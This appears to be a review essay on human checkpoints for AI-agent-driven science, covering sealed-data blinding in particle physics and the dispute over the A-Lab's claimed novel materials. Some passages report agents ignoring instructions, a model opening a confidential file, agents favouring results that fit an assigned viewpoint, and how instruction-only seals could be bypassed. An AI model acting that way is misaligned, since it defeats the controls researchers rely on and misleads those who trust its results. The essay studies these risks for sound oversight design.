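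A reviewer who works eight hours a day would add an average wait of 5.3 hours for each approval, or about 37 hours if she had to approve all seven phases. *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) describes a design closer to approving every phase, in which a physicist reviews the agent's output after every attempt and makes all the physics decisions. The physicist can catch mistakes earlier, but the agent can work only as fast as the physicist answers.

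Reading time may be a tighter limit than waiting time. The target length for final reports is 50 to 100 pages, so at two minutes a page, each would take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes to read. Agents working around the clock could bring more than four analyses a day to the checkpoint, which would require roughly 7 to 15 hours of reading.

### Errors before and after the opening

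The AI reviewers caught several mistakes. In the Higgs analysis, muon pairs from Z bosons had contaminated a background estimate. In another analysis, an overly simple theory inflated the measured strength of the strong force. Moreno and colleagues do not credit the person at the checkpoint with catching any error, so the study is poor evidence of how well human review works at that point. They list questions that probably need a specialist, such as whether the odd behaviour of a muon filter came from the data format or from a choice in the analysis.

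One doubtful result remains in the finished work. The agents measured the width of the Z boson, which reflects how quickly it decays, as 2.451 ± 0.012 gigaelectronvolts. The published value is 2.495 ± 0.004. The gap is 3.4 times the combined uncertainty, and a gap that large would happen by chance about once in 1,500 measurements. The discrepancy was easy to spot because there was a published value to compare against, which a new measurement would not have.

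Corrections made after the opening are harder to judge. The Higgs result is the ratio of the measured rate to the predicted rate, so the expected answer is 1, and the agents reported 1.20 ± 1.13. Suppose the first full analysis had given 0.3 and a new treatment of the background had then moved it to 1.2. The change might well be right, and both values would be compatible with 1 because the uncertainty is so large. But blinding is supposed to prevent corrections that are made after the opening and bring the result closer to the expected answer.

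Physicists do allow some changes to an analysis after the data are opened. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives the unwritten rule that nothing changes unless people would think it stupid not to change it, for instance if every dark-matter candidate had appeared at midnight on the same weekend of the month. A laboratory copying this design could require a second human approval for any such change and publish the results from before and after it.

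### Twenty analyses and one test

Suppose an agent looks for an effect that doesn't exist, using 20 independent analyses that each have a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

At 5.5 hours each, 20 analyses would take less than five days in sequence, or an afternoon in parallel. A reader who sees only the successful analysis cannot tell that the other 19 were run.

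With sealed data, the agent can try all 20 analyses on the open part, name one, and test it once on the sealed part. The chance of a false positive in that final test is 5%, however many analyses the agent tried first. The usual alternative is to make the threshold stricter with each attempt, which requires an honest count of the attempts. The approval has to cover one named analysis, because opening the sealed data for all 20 would bring the chance of at least one false positive back to 64%. The Higgs prompt called for a main analysis and three alternatives, so somebody had to decide which of the four would count before the data were opened.

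Better automated review would not solve this problem, because several sound analyses can disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents independently tested the same hypothesis on the same data. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86% of the agents' reports passed an independent AI review, and their conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing viewpoints on immigration and welfare, and found that they tended to pick whichever of their results suited their assigned viewpoint.

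The 10% sample weakens the seal slightly, because the final analysis includes it. The agents are supposed to use it only to look for faults. If they instead used it to compare 20 analyses and kept the best, the chance of a false positive on the full data would be about 14%. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) gives the standard remedy, which is to exclude any data that shaped the method from the final result. Excluding a tenth of the collisions would increase the statistical uncertainty by only about 5%.

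### How well the seal holds

Moreno and colleagues' system relies mostly on instructions to keep the data sealed. The agents have standing instructions not to touch the sealed region, and the agent that runs the final analysis checks a yes-or-no setting in a configuration file before it starts. Neither measure would stop an agent that ignored its instructions, and Moreno and colleagues report that agents do ignore instructions buried in a long context. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes an older model that opened a clinical-trial file after seeing that it was confidential.

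It would be safer to keep the sealed data where the agents have no permission to read them. *Jumbled* (2026) describes a stricter method, which divides the information needed to reveal the result among the data server, the researchers and whoever does the blinding, so that none of them can reveal it alone.

The agents may also already have the answer, because the collisions are public and most of the measurements repeat published ones. One prompt included the published number of neutrino types, 2.984. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an agent with explicit instructions not to tune its work towards published numbers, but instructions cannot remove numbers the model learned in training.

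*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) proposes replacing names with anonymous codes and comparing the model's answers with those it gives for the real names. Its example is the search for drug targets, and a chemist could hide the names of compounds in the same way. That would be risky if the agent also chose which compounds to mix, because it could no longer identify dangerous combinations.

Agents have one advantage over people here, because a team can make them forget what they have seen. Moreno and colleagues' system already starts a fresh agent for every task. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes rerunning an agent on random subsets of the data to estimate how often it selects an analysis because the result looks favourable. But the people who write the next prompt will still remember the results they saw.

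### Held-back samples in the laboratory

A materials laboratory could use the same design to analyse a finished set of measurements. Suppose it has tested 60 catalysts. Software locks away 12 results at random, an agent tries any number of models on the other 48, and a person then approves a single test on the 12. But a small sealed set gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model classifies nine of the 12 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. Catalysts from one batch can also share a fault, such as a mislabelled bottle, so it would be better to hold back whole batches.

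Chemists can often make new data instead, which is impossible once a collider has shut down. On a Ginkgo plate, the average yield of each recipe was uncertain by about 8.5%. Even if all 78 recipes were equally good, the best-looking one would seem about 20% better than the rest by chance. Repeating that recipe in four fresh wells would give an estimate without this bias, and no agent could look at the results early because they would not exist until the repeat was run.

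The design works badly when the laboratory needs each result to choose the next experiment, as it does in Bayesian optimization. If a campaign of 30 experiments, each lasting a day, sealed a third of its results, ten days of furnace time would do nothing to guide the search. The sealed third would not be a fair sample of all possible conditions either, because the software concentrates on conditions with good predicted results.

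One solution is to hide only part of the answer. Physicists sometimes add an unknown constant to a result during analysis. A laboratory could add the same hidden constant to every yield. The materials would keep their ranking, so the search could continue without anyone knowing whether the best one had reached the target. This would remove the temptation to stop or adjust the analysis as soon as a yield reached the target, but the measured yield of the top-ranked material would still tend to be an overestimate.

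Another approach is to seal something the search doesn't need. Ginkgo's trial of one recipe on twelve other proteins worked much like a sealed test. In *HERA* (2026), an agent measured quantum devices and judged how their layers were stacked. It could see its own measurements throughout, but it couldn't see an expert's conclusion until it had committed to its own. The Oak Ridge team did something similar with its reference data on the four oxide films.

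Temperatures, alarms and signs of instrument trouble should stay visible in any design, even if the yields are sealed. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that blinding can seriously hinder the search for systematic errors and hide unexpected events. At Oak Ridge, the agent noticed the failing ion source only because it could see the signal weaken.

A sealed sample also doesn't protect against a method that is wrong in the same way every time. If the software misidentifies a compound from its X-ray pattern, it will probably misidentify the sealed sample too, and the two results will agree.

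## When results become claims: the A-Lab

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic compounds by heating mixed powders. A dispute over its results centres on misread X-ray patterns. In November 2023 its researchers reported that it had attempted 58 compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them, which they called "novel materials" in their paper's title. A few months later, Chemistry World (2024) reported that outside chemists had reviewed the evidence and concluded that none of the 41 was new. The critics were impressed by the robots but objected to how the software had identified the products, and to the claim that the researchers then published.

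### From a computed target to a powder

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known and computed crystals. They kept crystals missing from the main database of experimental structures that lay on or within 0.01 electronvolts per atom of the hull. They dropped anything radioactive, toxic or very rare, and any composition that appeared in a handbook or a data set compiled from 24,000 papers. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 looked stable in air, and the team picked those whose ingredients were easy to get.

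For each target, a model found similar compounds in the literature and adapted up to five recipes from them. A second model, trained on past heating data, set the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours in batches of up to eight, ground the products and X-rayed each one for eight minutes. If the target made up more than half of a sample, the laboratory moved on to the next target. Otherwise, a program called ARROWS³ used the failures to design another recipe.

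ARROWS³ assumes that powders react two at a time. It repeats a failed recipe 300 °C cooler to see which intermediate compounds form first, then searches for ingredients that avoid the unhelpful intermediates. The first route to CaFe₂P₂O₉ passed through two very stable phosphates, which left only 0.008 electronvolts per atom to drive the last step. A route through a different intermediate left 0.077, and the yield rose by about 70%. The laboratory tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their targets. The whole loop depends on correctly identifying the compounds in each powder.

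### What an X-ray pattern can leave open

A crystal contains regularly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays reflect strongly from it only at angles where the reflections from successive layers line up. For layers a distance *d* apart, this happens when

λ = 2*d* sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains crystals in every orientation, so a detector sweeping through the angles records a row of peaks, which chemists plot against 2θ. The positions of the peaks give the distances between layers. Their heights depend on the atoms in the layers, but elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, are hard to tell apart.

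Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the difficulty. The database predicted an orderly crystal, in which layers with equal amounts of nickel and magnesium alternate with layers that contain magnesium but no nickel. That arrangement repeats every 4.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and should produce a peak at 21.1°. If the two metals are scattered at random instead, every layer is the same on average, the repeat distance halves, and the peak disappears. Chemists have studied such random mixtures, called solid solutions, for years. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that the A-Lab's pattern has no peak at 21.1°.

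The spacing of the atoms points the same way. In a solid solution it changes roughly in proportion to the composition, so

nickel share = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 26%,

where the three lengths, in ångströms, belong to pure magnesium oxide (4.214), the A-Lab's sample (4.203) and pure nickel oxide (4.172). The recipe contained one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, or 25%. The powder was therefore most likely a solid solution of a familiar kind.

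A mixture of compounds can also mislead, because its pattern is the sum of its components' patterns. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues got a better fit by assuming the powder contained four known substances. Two were leftover starting materials, and the other two together made up about 65% of the powder.

Chemists compare such explanations by Rietveld refinement. They assume a list of compounds, compute the pattern it would produce, and adjust details such as the atomic spacing until the computed pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the remaining misfit is

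*R*wp = √( Σ *w*(measured − computed)² / Σ *w*(measured)² ),

summed over all angles, with weights *w* that allow for noise. A low score means that the list is one possible explanation, but another list may score just as well. The score can also stay low when the one small peak that would settle the question is missing.

The A-Lab used a neural network to identify the compounds and a second program to refine the fit. It ran 100 copies of the network on each pattern, each copy with random parts removed. It took the most common answer and used the share of copies that gave that answer as its confidence. But all the copies were trained on the same reference patterns, so they could give the same wrong answer if the right one was missing from those references.

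### The critique

Leeman and colleagues, from Princeton University and University College London, examined the original 41 compounds and two more that the team had made with some manual work. According to the original paper, the target made up more than half of the sample for 36 of these 43 compounds. The critics found at least one problem with 35 of the 36.

| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 | Example |
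|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often with strong peaks unexplained | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| Fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | Five relatives of Naples yellow, an ancient pigment |
| Compound already on record | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The failure to account for disorder affects two-thirds of the compounds and starts with the predictions. The Materials Project describes every crystal as perfectly ordered, because standard calculations cannot easily handle a site that two elements share at random. Real oxides are often disordered, so a predicted "new" compound may be an ordered version of one that chemists made decades ago.

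In at least one case, the A-Lab's scans could not have distinguished the target from a known compound. The peak that would distinguish ordered MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ from its known disordered relative is at 9.3°, and the scans started at 10°. A chemist might have caught this by asking, before the robots started, how to tell each target from its known relatives.

Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made three of its targets, but other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. They conclude that the laboratory discovered no new materials. They reconstructed the measurements by tracing the published graphs, though, and do not present their fits as definitive. They also don't rule out that a different recipe could produce the ordered compounds.

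### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already replied in December 2023 to the first objections, which Robert Palgrave of University College London had posted online. According to Chemistry World, Ceder published extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the laboratory, but a claim to have made a new material has to meet the same standard whether a person or software did the refinement. The group also explained that the compounds were new to the A-Lab, whose software had no earlier recipes for them.

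Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, dates the formal correction to January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the software's training data by mistake. That left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the successes and found the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could produce similar patterns. Referees checked the re-analysis. The correction also states that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and the paper's title no longer includes "novel".

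The two sides still disagree about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of a target if it has the same crystal structure and overall composition, so they still list Mg₃NiO₄ as a success after manual regrinding. Leeman and colleagues regard the ordered and disordered versions as different materials because they can differ in properties such as magnetism and conductivity.

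They also disagree about the evidence. Szymanski and colleagues found that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included. Leeman and colleagues had argued that at least 40 of the original 43 could be interpreted as showing that the target was absent. Both groups used the same scans, so another refinement probably won't settle the matter. Measuring the elements in individual grains would help identify mixtures, and neutrons can reveal some kinds of order that X-rays miss. Less disagreement remains about novelty, since the corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

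Corrections also spread unevenly. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, a review from October 2026, gives the corrected count of 36 out of 57 but still calls the compounds novel. Another review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, gives the original figure of 41 new compounds.

### The missing review

If an experienced crystallographer needed an hour for each of the 41 patterns behind the original claim, checking them all would take about five working days, after a campaign in which the robots ran around the clock for 17 days. At four hours per pattern, it would take about four weeks, compared with the two years between the paper and its correction. The check would not have delayed any experiments, because the campaign was over. The A-Lab also makes several grams of each product, which is enough for further tests.

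Some problems would have taken much less than an hour to find. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the patterns from supposedly different products were identical. Someone who compared them side by side would probably have noticed.

People did look at some of the patterns before publication, and Nature's referees reviewed the paper. When the automated refinement fitted badly, the team analysed the pattern by hand, and if they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target. This is why some fitted structures differ from the predictions. Blinding is meant to prevent adjustments like this, made after seeing the pattern.

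A person was therefore involved, but apparently nobody insisted on checking whether known compounds would fit equally well. A reviewer asked only whether the target fits will tend to look for ways to make it fit. In the later re-analysis, Szymanski and colleagues compared the target with known alternatives and withdrew four of the 40 successes.

Leeman and colleagues' recommendations would fit on a short form where the researcher states in what sense the material is new, which known compounds might explain the pattern, and which elements a separate measurement detected. Until she can fill it in, she could describe the pattern as consistent with the target without calling the material new.

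The critics also warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse the samples. This is a real concern if someone reads every pattern. At an hour each, 21 samples a day would require two to three crystallographers working every day. Checking only the results the team wants to publish is far less work.

### When a wrong label changes the next experiment

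Checking for some of the A-Lab's errors could wait until publication. For example, whether somebody had already reported MnAgO₂ doesn't affect what the furnace does next. Misidentifying a powder is more serious, because the laboratory uses the identification to choose its next experiments.

If the software wrongly identifies a target as more than half of a sample, the laboratory stops trying to make it. Wrong labels can also enter a shared record of which pairs of compounds react and what they form. The 2023 campaign recorded 88 of these pairwise reactions. When a recipe leads to the same intermediates as an earlier failure, the laboratory does not try it at higher temperatures, which can reduce the number of recipes to test by up to 80%.

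If the software mistakes one intermediate for another and records a dead end that doesn't exist, the laboratory may avoid good recipes for both current and later targets. Because it never runs those recipes, no result will contradict the record. The opposite mistake, recording a promising reaction that doesn't happen, is easier to discover because the reaction won't occur when the laboratory tries it.

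Szymanski and colleagues respond that the software is generally reliable at identifying the main compound in a sample, and that this is what guides the search. This is only partly reassuring, because the low-temperature runs are meant to find intermediates, which often occur in mixtures, and the team concedes that the software may not identify mixtures conclusively. The re-analysis by hand could not help with this because it took place after the laboratory had made its decisions.

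A chemist could review the reactions inside the loop in about an hour and 20 minutes a day, since the 88 reactions amount to about five a day and each check might take 15 minutes. She could do this while the next batch was in the furnace, because heating a batch to 1,000 °C and holding it there takes about seven hours. The laboratory would not have to wait for her, because the software could use an unchecked entry to suggest experiments, though not to rule any out.

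### The A-Lab in 2026

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work halts and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Szymanski and colleagues reported an average exception rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half. If that means 3.9% of samples, a laboratory making 21 a day would have a problem on most days.

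These alerts are for equipment failures, which are easy to detect because the robot can't continue. A misread pattern looks like any other result, so the next experiment can start without waking anyone. According to Scientific American, people at the A-Lab improve the machines, set the direction of research and decide what to test next, while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round.

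The group has also changed how it identifies compounds. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, now in use at the A-Lab, that searches for every combination of known compounds that could plausibly explain a pattern. It adds one compound at a time, up to five, and stops when another would improve the fit by less than 2%. It then reports all the combinations that fit about equally well. Users can include a predicted compound in the search to check whether a known one fits just as well, a comparison the 2023 claims needed. If one does, the program flags this and suggests measuring the elements.

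The pattern from one powder containing lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen had four possible explanations, with misfits between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four included the same two main compounds but differed on the third, which could have been silica or one of several cobalt compounds. An expert could not have chosen between them from the pattern alone, so sending her such a case helps only if she knows something about how the sample was made or can order another measurement.

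Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 powders from reactions in the A-Lab. Its best answer accounted for every peak in 15 of them, compared with 16 for a human expert and seven for a widely used commercial program. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the comparison was not independent. An answer can also account for every peak and still be wrong. A test on 20 mixtures of known ingredients is more convincing. Dara identified all 20 correctly from eight-minute scans and 18 from two-minute scans.

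The program is fast enough for the loop, with a median time of 89 seconds per pattern. But it can't identify a compound that is missing from its database, and it sometimes proposes an implausible one, such as metallic sodium in a powder that has been exposed to air. Fei and colleagues leave the choice between explanations to experts or further measurements. Neither may be available overnight, so the loop needs a rule for handling four possible explanations. It could continue if all four lead to the same next experiment, and otherwise hold that sample until morning.

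A grading system could help decide which diffraction patterns a person should check. *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) sorts identifications into four levels, from high confidence to rejection, and reports the evidence for each. It averages the support for all proposed compounds, so a strong match for the main one cannot hide a weak match for another. A laboratory could add top-level identifications directly to its records and send those in the two middle levels to a chemist.

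In the newer laboratory that Ceder's group built for moisture-sensitive lithium compounds, the labels can also prompt follow-up experiments. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* describes one AI agent that looks for anomalies, such as an unexpected compound in a pattern, then proposes an explanation and an experiment to test it. A misidentified compound could easily look like an anomaly and lead to an experiment that takes up a place in a 21-hour heating cycle, although that experiment might expose the mistake.

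The campaign's measure of success also depends on the labels. The number of samples that conducted well and consisted mostly of the intended structure rose from one in the agents' first 75 (1.33%) to four in their last 75 (5.33%). Chance alone would produce an increase at least this large nearly one time in five, and a single misread pattern would change the comparison noticeably.

This laboratory already has a natural place for a review, because a person has to seal each sample with film before it goes to the X-ray machine. The laboratory handles at most 12 samples a day, so a chemist who spent ten minutes on each pattern could review them all in at most two hours, before the results reach the agents.
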